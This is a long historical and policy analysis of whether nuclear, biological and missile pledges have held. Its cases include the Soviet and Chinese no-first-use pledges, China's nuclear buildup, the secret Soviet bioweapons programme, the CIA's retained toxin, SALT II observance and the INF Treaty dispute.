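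In November 1993 President Boris Yeltsin approved a new military doctrine for Russia that omitted the no-first-use pledge. Russia now promised only that it would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Nonproliferation Treaty, except those that attacked it alongside a nuclear power. The military balance had reversed. Russia's conventional forces were decaying and the Warsaw Pact no longer existed, so Moscow now needed the threat of first use, much as NATO had before. The latest version of the doctrine, from November 2024, appears to widen the circumstances in which Russia could use nuclear weapons, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

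From 1982 to 1993, Moscow technically kept its pledge but made it meaningless in practice, and Russia then openly withdrew it. The pledge lasted about as long as Moscow's superiority in conventional forces, which had meant that it gave up little by making it.

### What China promised, and whether anything has tested it

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964 and published its pledge the same day. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) declares that China will not be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". Much of the text attacks the United States for nuclear blackmail. It also dismisses the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty as "a big fraud" and proposes a summit of all the world's countries to agree, as a first step, not to use nuclear weapons.

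The pledge cost Beijing almost nothing at the time. A country with a single tested device could not have gained from attacking either superpower.

China has not broken its pledge in sixty years, since it has never used a nuclear weapon in war. But this is little evidence that the pledge restrained China, because countries that reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first have behaved the same way over that period. The United States has not used one since 1945, and Britain and France never have.

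A severe test of China's pledge would be a war in which China could gain a great deal, or avoid a disaster, by using nuclear weapons first. China came closest to such a war in 1969, when its troops fought Soviet troops on their shared border. Perkovich (2026) calls these the first armed clashes directly involving nuclear-weapon states. The fighting stayed limited, and Chinese first use would have invited destruction by a far stronger enemy, so fear alone was enough reason for China not to use nuclear weapons.

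The crisis did put some strain on the idea. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, recounts from Chinese sources that China rushed the warhead for one of its missiles into production before testing it, and that the military proposed tactical nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion. Such weapons deter a conventional invasion only if the invader believes the defender might use them first.

A war over Taiwan would be a much harder test of China's pledge. According to a passage quoted in *Nuclear Arsenal of China*, the US Department of Defense thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if a conventional defeat in such a war gravely threatened the regime's survival. This is a rival's guess about a war that has not happened, but any government would be most tempted to abandon such a pledge in that kind of situation, and China has not yet been in one.

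### A small arsenal with its warheads in storage

It is easier to investigate whether the pledge has shaped China's forces. A state that plans only to retaliate needs enough weapons that those surviving an attack can do unacceptable damage in return. It does not need thousands of warheads, because it is not trying to destroy the enemy's missiles before they are launched. China's arsenal fitted that description for half a century. Zhang puts it at about 290 warheads as late as 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. In the 1980s, once the force could hit Soviet cities, Chinese leaders judged it sufficient and stopped both expanding it and producing the material for more bombs.

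China has also kept most of its warheads away from its missiles. A report described by The Washington Times (2026) places the main store at a hardened site called Hongchuan, near Baoji. In a crisis, its staff would send warheads by rail, road or sometimes air to six other bases, and from there to missile brigades. This makes it hard for China to prepare a surprise attack unseen. China also accepts the risk that an enemy could cripple its ability to retaliate by destroying the store, so a rival should give this restraint more weight than another statement. Estimates by Kristensen and Korda for January 2026 show how far China differs from the two largest nuclear powers.

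| Country | Warheads in the military stockpile | Warheads on missiles or at operational bases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 48% |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 41% |
| China | 620 | 34 | 5% |

The Chinese figure of 34 is uncertain because it rests partly on American claims that a few mobile missile units load warheads during exercises and that submarines on patrol may carry them. If these claims are right, China has begun to relax its old practice of keeping warheads off its missiles in peacetime.

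The pledge did not necessarily produce these habits. Years before China made it, Premier Zhou Enlai said in 1957 that the force "should not be large", and Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. More likely, the pledge and the small arsenal both grew out of the belief that nuclear weapons were useful for resisting blackmail and for little else, though China's poverty probably also limited the arsenal.

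### The build-up since 2019

The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and in the "low 600s through 2024" in its latest report (Erickson, 2025). American officials expect more than 1,000 by 2030. Growth has slowed for now. The Pentagon noted slower production (Army Times, 2025), and SIPRI's estimate rose by only 20 during 2025. To pass 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add more than 75 warheads a year.

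A faster pace is quite possible, because China has built launchers before the warheads to arm them. Since 2020 it has built about 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields, and the Pentagon says more than 100 now hold missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that the silo force has about 150 warheads, roughly half of what it will eventually carry.

A larger stockpile does not in itself contradict a promise not to fire first. The silos raise a harder question because they give China a reason to adopt launch on warning, which means firing back once sensors detect an attack but before it lands. Silos cannot move and satellites can see them, so a missile inside one may be lost unless it leaves before the enemy's warheads arrive. The Pentagon says that China has at least three early-warning satellites, which can reportedly detect an intercontinental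 missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground radars would then confirm the detection. Liang (2026) reports in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that China also launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024.

A state that launches on warning can still say its enemy went first if the warning is correct. But if the warning is false, or the incoming missiles carry conventional explosives, that state will have started a nuclear war while believing it was keeping its promise. China was protected from this mistake because it stored warheads separately from its missiles, which made a fast launch impossible. That protection weakens as China arms missiles in advance.

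A related problem is that the pledge, read literally, forbids a nuclear reply to a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces, however much damage the attack does. American precision weapons might be able to destroy some Chinese nuclear missiles without any nuclear explosion, perhaps by accident. China's DF-26, for instance, is a regional missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the Bulletin assumes that about a third of its 300 launchers have a nuclear role. Some Chinese specialists find the restriction hard to accept. In 2021 Sha Zukang, a former disarmament ambassador, said that China should review the policy and "fine-tune" it, according to the South China Morning Post's *China backs ‘no first use’ nuclear policy*. The government reaffirmed the pledge the following month. Sha's proposal is modest evidence that the pledge constrains Beijing to some degree,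 since otherwise there would be no need to loosen it.

### The Chinese reply to Western doubts

Beijing says its policy has not changed. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper that the State Council Information Office published in November, restated the pledge and said that China keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security". It also listed early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is improving, but it gave no warhead numbers and did not acknowledge the build-up. In June 2026, a defence ministry spokesman responded to SIPRI's figures in much the same way, according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026).

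Zhang makes a much better case than either official text. A state that promises not to strike first needs a force that can survive a first strike, and the size it needs depends on the enemy. China built its old arsenal against the Soviet Union and had almost no means of retaliating against the United States, then a near-ally. After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary. American forces could threaten China's few long-range missiles on the ground, and American missile defences might stop any that survived. In Zhang's account, China is applying its old standard, a reliable ability to strike back, to a stronger opponent.

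Zhang's argument explains the long-range missiles well, but it is weaker on the low-yield warheads that the Pentagon says China is seeking, partly to deter non-nuclear military action. If the Pentagon is right, China is preparing to threaten first use. The argument also weakens the claim that the pledge keeps the arsenal small, because it implies that China sets the arsenal's size in response to its adversary and not because of its promise. A "minimum level" with no number attached could mean 200 warheads or 1,000. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described experts as divided between those who see the buildup as a response to new American weapons and those who see it as a shift towards a more aggressive strategy. Its report rejected both explanations as incomplete.

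China could answer some of these doubts by letting outsiders see more of its nuclear forces. *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025), by Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, explains why it has not. Wu argues that theories of arms control drawn from American-Soviet experience do not fit the weaker party in an unequal relationship. China has traditionally protected its military modernisation, put building capabilities ahead of reassuring others, and kept a high level of secrecy. A small force survives partly because the enemy does not know where everything is. A declaration is an attractive form of arms control for such a state because it reveals nothing. The white paper presents this as openness, calling the no-first-use policy itself the most practical measure of transparency. Wu adds that the approach faces new challenges as China's forces grow, and the 320 new silos do make it harder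 for China to argue that it is the weaker party.

### Why rivals seldom believe the pledge

*When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Michelini and Narang, 2024) examines how adversaries reacted to the Soviet, Chinese and Indian pledges. It compares the predictions of costly signaling theory, to which Fearon's work belongs, with the available evidence of what rival governments thought. Rivals found a pledge credible only if political relations were already fairly good, or if the state making it had no military ability to strike them first. The pledge itself made little difference to either condition.

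The finding fits China's history with Washington. For decades the United States had little to fear from Chinese first use, because few Chinese missiles could reach it and relations were friendly for part of that time. More Chinese missiles can reach it now, and relations have worsened. American officials would therefore have become more suspicious even if Chinese intentions had not changed.

Three countries make a small sample, and the records of what governments privately believed are incomplete. The study also measures whether rivals believed a pledge, not whether the government that made it was sincere. Even a sincere pledge has little of the calming effect such pledges are supposed to have if a rival dismisses it.

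### Mutual pledges and the American refusal

In January 1994 China sent the United States, Russia, Britain and France a draft treaty on mutual no first use. Only Russia agreed to anything similar. That September the Chinese and Russian presidents declared that their countries would not use nuclear weapons first against each other or aim strategic nuclear missiles at each other. Russia had dropped its general no-first-use pledge only ten months earlier, so it was keeping the option of first use against NATO while renouncing it against China, with which its relations were improving. The two governments wrote the no-first-use promise into their 2001 friendship treaty, which made it legally binding but added no verification.

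Neither country has broken the pledge, though Russian planners seem not to have relied on it. In 2024 the Financial Times described leaked Russian military papers from 2008 to 2014 that included training scenarios for tactical nuclear strikes on an invading Chinese army. These scenarios suggest that officers did not treat the pledge as a limit on their planning, although, as with the East German files, they do not show a decision to launch.

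In July 2024, China again proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty conclude a mutual no-first-use treaty or at least issue a political statement. It repeated the proposal in its 2025 white paper.

The United States has made no such pledge, but it has considered one several times. The Obama administration reportedly rejected the idea twice (National Institute for Public Policy, 2021). Joe Biden entered office wanting to declare that the sole purpose of American nuclear weapons was to deter or respond to a nuclear attack. His administration rejected both that declaration and a no-first-use pledge in its 2022 policy review, saying that rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do damage on a strategic scale.

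Allies are the other main reason. Washington has promised to defend countries such as Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and some of them fear a conventional attack that American troops could not stop in time. Narang and Panda (2021), in *Sole Purpose Is Not No First Use*, observe that adversaries care more about American capabilities than American declarations, while allies care a great deal about the declarations because their existence may depend on them. An American pledge might therefore worry Tokyo and Seoul without reassuring Beijing, which would still face 1,770 deployed American warheads. Supporters of a pledge still expect it to reduce hostility and make a crisis less dangerous, but the evidence from Talmadge and colleagues suggests that relations would have to improve first.

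## The renunciation of biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

Only a war could show whether a government would honour a no-first-use pledge. A promise not to possess a weapon is easier to judge, because a government can break it in peacetime, and an accident, a defector or an archive may later reveal the breach. Biological weapons use disease, or poisons that living things produce, to harm people, animals or crops. The United States renounced them by declaration in 1969, and nobody has shown that it broke this pledge, apart from keeping one small store of toxin. The Soviet Union renounced them by treaty in 1972 but then secretly built what Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, calls by far the world's largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme.

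### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all biological weapons, lethal or incapacitating, and limit its research to defence. He asked the Pentagon how to dispose of the existing stocks and endorsed a British draft treaty banning such weapons everywhere. The written order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), went out the same day to senior officials, including the director of the CIA.

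The decision followed a six-month review of chemical and biological weapons, which Bidgood and Revill describe. The President's Science Advisory Committee told Nixon that biological weapons acted slowly, had unpredictable effects and did not keep well in storage. It saw little use for them on the battlefield or as a deterrent. The National Security Council agreed, but it wanted to keep chemical weapons, which it thought helped to deter enemies. The United States also had a large nuclear arsenal that was far more reliable than biological weapons.

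Nixon was giving up biological weapons that might well have worked but that his government did not need. The US Army had tested them extensively on land and at sea, and by its own calculations it had solved the problem of how to mount a large-scale attack.

Officials also worried that the weapons would spread. The CIA had warned in 1964 that even many poorer countries would face few obstacles to acquiring some chemical or biological capability. The United States had a large lead in expensive weapons, so it had good reason to discourage cheap ones. At home, 5,000 scientists had petitioned for a review of American policy, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was drawing criticism abroad. Nixon wanted to look like a peacemaker, but he seems to have had little interest in the subject. In private he was dismissive of the treaty that followed, and he left the renunciation out of his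 memoirs.

The announcement left unclear whether it covered toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Because toxins are not themselves alive, officials could have classed them as chemicals and kept them, but in February 1970 the White House renounced toxin weapons too. The United States began destroying the stocks in July 1971 and continued into 1972. Newspapers reported widely on the destruction, and Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers could read all of the coverage.

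### The toxin that the CIA kept

One small stock of toxins survived. Since 1952 the CIA had paid for work at the Army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, which kept poisons for the agency's possible use in secret operations. In 1970 the Army destroyed what it held for the CIA, but about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a few milligrams of cobra venom had already gone to a CIA storeroom.

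At hearings published in the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the CIA's director, William Colby, explained what had happened. The retired chief of the branch responsible said he had decided to keep the toxin after talking to the project officer, because it had been so hard and expensive to isolate that destroying it made no sense to him. Neither man told his superiors. Colby's own explanation, quoted in Time, was that people absorbed in the work "simply couldn't bear to see the stuff destroyed". Richard Helms, the director in 1970, recalled orally ordering the destruction of the CIA's stock, but Nathan Gordon, the chemist then in charge of the toxin, said he never received such an order.

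The store was discovered because Colby had repeatedly told his staff to report anything questionable in the agency's past. In April 1975 an officer mentioned the Fort Detrick project, and investigators searched for the toxin and found it on 20 May. The CIA informed the White House at once and a Senate committee the following month. The committee held public hearings in September.

By then the toxin had sat in the storeroom for five years in breach of Nixon's order. For about the last two months, keeping it was also hard to reconcile with the new treaty, which took effect in March 1975 and allows such substances only for peaceful or protective purposes. The quantity was militarily insignificant, and there is no sign that Nixon or Helms wanted to keep it. Even so, two middle-ranking officials had broken their government's promise without their superiors' knowledge. The agency's secrecy made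 this easier, since only two or three of its officers at any time were cleared for the Fort Detrick work.

### A treaty without inspectors

Diplomats had always negotiated over chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because agreement on them looked easier. The Soviet Union resisted until 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a summary from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. It then proposed its own draft, and on 5 August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical texts. Bidgood and Revill report that the two governments had considerably weakened the British proposal. Both seem to have cared more about the talks on nuclear missiles, which this treaty could make easier.

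The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 10 April 1972, and the three governments became its depositaries, which keep the treaty's official documents. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and transfer of biological and toxin weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. It does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto.

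France abstained in the General Assembly vote on the convention, partly because it thought the international controls were inadequate. The Chinese representative called the convention a "sham" because it did not cover chemical weapons, and China did not join until 1984.

### The Soviet decision

The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s the work was going so badly that, according to one scientist who took part, commanders considered ending it. Zilinskas puts much of the blame on Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who persuaded Joseph Stalin and Nikita Khrushchev to suppress modern genetics. When Lysenko lost his influence in 1964, most Soviet microbiologists knew little of the molecular biology that was transforming their field in the West.

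Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who had risen fast in the Communist Party, wanted the Soviet Union to catch up. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the party's Central Committee that the country needed the new biology for weapons, and that the effort would require long-term support like that given to the nuclear programme. According to a possibly apocryphal story, he remarked that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Several of his former colleagues thought he had no personal interest in weapons and saw them as a route to money and power. General Yefim Smirnov argued for the same programme within the armed forces.

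This account rests on interviews and memoirs, because the official papers are still secret. The story of the letter comes from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had heard about it from friends but had not read it. The date of the final decision is also uncertain. Zilinskas places it between 1969 and 1971 in some passages and in about 1972 in another. If the earlier dates are right, the Soviet leadership chose to build the weapons at about the time it agreed to negotiate a ban on them, and signed the convention in bad faith.

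A secret decree started the new programme in 1973. Much of the work was assigned to Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical company. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. The programme ran for almost two decades after the convention was signed.

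### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified documents. A military biological facility was just upwind of the affected district. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the military did not tell local health authorities what they were dealing with, though doing so might have saved lives. When the news reached the West that autumn, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

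American officials said that the bacteria had escaped from the military facility. They were right but could not prove it, and some American scientists thought they were wrong. In 1988 the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* called the evidence "largely discredited" and criticised Washington for repeating the charge every year. It was equally scathing about "yellow rain", an American allegation of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan that nobody has confirmed. An outsider at the time had no good way to tell which of the two charges to believe.

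Russian and American scientists settled the question after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, which contaminated meat would not explain.

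The leak alone did not prove that Moscow was breaking the convention, which allows states to study dangerous diseases to protect people against them. Soviet officials could have admitted an accident in a defensive laboratory. Instead they denied any accident and had to defend that story for more than ten years.

### How the programme came to light

Satellites had little chance of detecting work done inside laboratories, so exposing the programme required an insider. In October 1989 Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the whole system. Britain shared his account with the United States.

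Neither government confronted Moscow straight away. President George H. W. Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev in Malta about five weeks later and did not mention the subject (Hoffman, 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*). The Berlin Wall had just fallen, Gorbachev's position at home was weakening, and the two men had Germany's future to discuss.

Kremlin papers that Hoffman obtained show that in January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all of Moscow's previous statements that it had no biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry gave in the next day.

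On 14 May the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Politburo, the party's ruling body, sent Gorbachev an account of the programme. The account was so selective that Hoffman concludes officials were deceiving their own president as well as the world. It is unclear how much Gorbachev had known before then. That August the talking points for his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, still included "We have no biological weapons". Shevardnadze later alluded to the episode in his memoirs, where he wrote that "lying is always unproductive".

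After long negotiations, British and American experts visited parts of the complex in January 1991 and left more suspicious. In 1992 a second senior scientist defected, and President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive work and publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention.

That September Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open sites to one another under what became known as the trilateral process. Western teams visited some of Russia's civilian sites, and Russian teams visited American and British ones. But the Russian military refused to open its biological institutes, and the visits dwindled and then ended in the mid-1990s. Although Russia's president had admitted that the programme existed, outsiders could not establish that all of it had stopped.

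### Why one promise held and the other did not

The Americans and the Soviets assessed the same weapons at about the same time and reached opposite conclusions. The military facts do not fully explain the difference. Both had nuclear arsenals, and Zilinskas thinks that many of the highest Soviet defence officials had also come to regard biological weapons as superfluous. The General Staff believed that the overall balance of power favoured the United States, which made any new weapon more attractive. But the advice that leaders received seems to have mattered too. Nixon's scientists lost nothing by telling him that biological weapons were not worth having, whereas Ovchinnikov could rebuild Soviet biology only by telling his leaders that they needed such weapons.

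Soviet officials may also have believed that the Americans were cheating. In the late 1960s American intelligence ran a covert deception campaign implying that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a longer history by Zilinskas and his fellow historian Milton Leitenberg, who call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. In the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they add that it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. The 1975 public hearings on the CIA's toxin are unlikely to have reassured Soviet officials.

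It is hard to say how much this deception mattered. A Soviet decree of August 1967 had already ordered preparations in response to the American programme, which was real at the time. If the Soviet military would have dismissed any American assurance, as senior Russian academics later suggested, the deception changed little. It also cannot explain the secrecy, because a government that believed its rival was cheating could have accused it or used its right to leave the convention. Moscow stayed in and kept benefiting from everyone else's restraint.

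The Soviet government could also keep a secret from its own people for longer than the US government could. The CIA's toxin stayed hidden for only five years, even though almost nobody knew about it, and within months of a director asking questions, the matter was before a Senate committee. The Soviet programme employed the staff of about fifty institutes, yet no newspaper or parliament exposed it. The Soviet officials who knew the truth in 1990 used that knowledge to keep the official story consistent.

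Inspections might have helped, but probably less than one would expect. Much of the equipment and knowledge needed for biological weapons also has peaceful uses, and the experts who toured Soviet sites in 1991 left with suspicions but no proof. Regular visits would still have made it riskier to run such a large programme, and a refusal to admit inspectors would have been informative.

Moscow also suffered little when the breach was discovered. Washington and London had a first-hand witness by the end of 1989, but they protested privately because they wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on other issues. Ikle had pointed out this weakness. The Soviet leaders risked detection but seem to have had little reason to fear the consequences.

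The United States kept its promise better than the Soviet Union did, even though the American promise had less legal force at first, because the American government had already decided that it did not want the weapons. The American promise began as a declaration that Nixon or any successor could have withdrawn, whereas the Soviet promise was binding in international law from the start and the Soviet government had helped to write it.

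### Charges that remain open

Russia no longer stands by Yeltsin's admission. Since Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials have maintained that the Soviet programme was purely defensive, which Zilinskas calls a lie. He points out that the military institutes remain closed and that Putin has spoken of developing new weapons based on genetics, among other technologies. This is reason for suspicion but does not show that an offensive programme exists. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe the position as "ambiguous and unsatisfactory".

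The U.S. State Department (2025) gave Russia, China, North Korea and Iran a chapter each in the biological part of its compliance report. According to The Washington Times (2025), American officials said that research in Russia raised concerns about its adherence to the convention. They also said that China's military had continued biological and toxin research with possible military uses in 2024, partly with the help of AI, and complained again that Beijing had not disclosed enough. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) restates the country's general position that it has always favoured the complete prohibition and destruction of weapons of mass destruction.

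Some Russian scholars, in turn, maintain that American biological weapons research continued after 1969. They have not proved this, but it is hard for Washington to disprove because some of its defensive research is secret. In the study by Bidgood and Revill, Christopher Park suggests that governments could ease such fears without negotiation by volunteering more information about their biodefence and classified research.

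Members of the convention spent years drafting a protocol that would provide for declarations and site visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American secrets. According to CBW Events (2026), a working group of member states was due to meet in Geneva for the ninth time in August 2026, with compliance and verification still among its topics.

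## Promises to observe missile and warhead limits without a treaty in force

Satellites can monitor missile silos, submarines in port and bombers on runways far more easily than they can monitor laboratory work. Washington and Moscow have therefore been able to promise to respect limits on long-range weapons without a working treaty, since each could still check much of what the other did. They made such promises in the 1980s about SALT II, which never entered into force, and after 2023 about New START, whose inspections and data exchanges had stopped. Russia also promised unilaterally not to deploy a class of missile that a collapsed treaty had banned.

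### SALT II, 1979 to 1986

President Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers. Within that total it set several lower limits, including a combined 1,320 for missiles with several separately aimed warheads and bombers with cruise missiles. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. Carter and then Ronald Reagan nevertheless agreed to keep to its terms if the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

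Reagan had called SALT II "fatally flawed" during his 1980 campaign. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1986), he said he had decided in 1982 not to "undercut" it because he wanted a good atmosphere for talks on deeper cuts. The treaty would have expired on 31 December 1985 even if the Senate had ratified it, but the White House announced that the United States would go on observing it "until we say differently" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*).

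To stay under the ceilings, each side had to scrap old weapons as new ones entered service. The Soviet government claimed to have dismantled 93 strategic weapons for this purpose, against 16 on the American side, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Moscow unsurprised by US shift on SALT II*. Such figures are weak evidence of sacrifice, because both sides had ageing weapons to retire. Reagan admitted that two submarines he ordered dismantled in 1986 had exhausted reactor cores, and that he did not think refuelling them was worth the money.

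The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking some of SALT II's more detailed rules. The treaty allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union named the SS-24 as its new type but also deployed the SS-25, which it described as a modernised version of the SS-13. A modernised missile was allowed to carry at most 5 percent more weight than the original, and Gertz (1986), citing a leaked American report, wrote that the SS-25 carried 50 percent more. The administration also alleged that deploying the SS-25 had put the Soviet Union over one of the treaty's numerical limits. TASS replied that there was no second new type, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

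A related charge concerned telemetry, the radio data a missile sends back during a test flight. SALT II allowed a state to encrypt telemetry unless this impeded verification, but the two governments disagreed about when it did. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the Office of the Historian, Reagan complained that the Soviet Union was encrypting almost all of its telemetry. The encryption made the dispute over the SS-25 harder to settle, because telemetry helps outsiders work out how much a missile can carry.

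The American case on the SS-25 looks stronger, because the missile was carried on a truck while the SS-13 sat in a silo. But Moscow had notified Washington of the deployment, so the two sides were arguing over how to classify a missile they both knew about. Reagan also complained about a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, which came under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, not SALT II. The Soviet foreign minister conceded in 1989 that the radar violated that treaty.

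SALT II's main ceilings on multiple-warhead missiles held. In May 1986 Reagan complained that Soviet forces had grown "to within a few launchers" of two of these ceilings, which means they had not exceeded either. Over the same period the number of warheads on Soviet ballistic missiles rose from about 7,000 to more than 9,000, since SALT II limited launchers and not warheads. Both governments could keep such a promise for years because it interfered with few of their plans.

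Keeping the promise would soon require the United States to give up more weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* estimated in 1985 that the country would have to dismantle between 1,320 and 2,240 warheads on multiple-warhead missiles by 1991. The Soviet Union would have to give up about 558 missiles, only 112 of them with multiple warheads. Heritage, a conservative think tank, was arguing against unconditional compliance. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat, thought that abandoning the limits would favour the Soviet Union, which could produce more missiles in the near term.

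On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. It would exceed them late that year by equipping a 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles and scrapping nothing in return. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, told him in a *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* that delaying the bomber until late in the year would carry no significant military penalty, and that breaching the limits would have "propaganda costs".

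The bomber landed at its base in Texas on 28 November, equipped to carry 12 cruise missiles but with none on board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*. The Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* reported that the rest of NATO had urged Reagan to reconsider, and that Britain, West Germany, Canada and the Netherlands publicly deplored the step.

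The deployment was an open withdrawal from a political commitment, though Time called it "the first acknowledged violation of a major arms accord by a superpower". The treaty had never entered into force, Reagan had made American observance conditional from the start, and he gave six months' notice.

A week later the Soviet government declared that it would stay within the limits "for the time being". A deputy foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, told journalists that one more bomber had not changed the strategic picture but might open "the floodgates" to other breaches. His remarks appear in the Joint Publications Research Service's *Worldwide Report* (1987), an American collection of translations. Reagan promised not to deploy more long-range launchers or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union, as long as the threat did not change significantly. Each side's total number of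 launchers changed little before the two governments signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in 1991.

### The missiles banned in 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed in December 1987, went further than any SALT agreement. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspections continued until 2001, after which each side had to rely on its own intelligence.

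In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The treaty allowed a state to test a longer-range cruise missile from a fixed land-based launcher if it meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had used this exception as cover, first firing the missile from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, then firing the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile of a type the treaty banned.

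Russia at first denied that any such missile existed. After American officials publicly named the 9M729, Russia acknowledged it but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russian officers showed foreign military attachés the launcher and the tube that holds the missile. Officials from the United States and most other NATO countries stayed away, and the display could not have proved the missile's range. Russia also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, which the United States denied.

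American officials published little of their evidence on the 9M729. But the Dutch government said in 2018 that it had confirmed the missile's development from its own sources, and NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American charge that December. This is better support than the United States has offered for its charge that China secretly tested a nuclear device.

The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019. The Federation of American Scientists noted that only 16 days later, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. The test used a launcher from the same family as the US launchers in Romania. This lent some support to Russia's complaint about those launchers, although Washington maintained that they lacked the equipment to fire Tomahawks.

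President Vladimir Putin promised in 2019 that Russia would not deploy ground-launched intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there, and he invited NATO to reciprocate. Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general, said the offer was not credible because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Russia claimed a range for that missile that put it outside the moratorium. If NATO had reciprocated, Russia would have kept the 9M729, while NATO, which had no such missiles in Europe, would have given up the option of matching it.

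Putin partly answered this objection in October 2020 by offering to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia and proposing mutual inspections, which would also have covered American missile-defence sites. Russia could have driven mobile missiles back across the Urals within days, so the offer to keep them out was worth little without inspections. President Emmanuel Macron of France had already argued that the moratorium deserved discussion, but NATO did not take it up. Testing the offer of inspections would probably have done the alliance little harm and might have shown whether Russia meant it.

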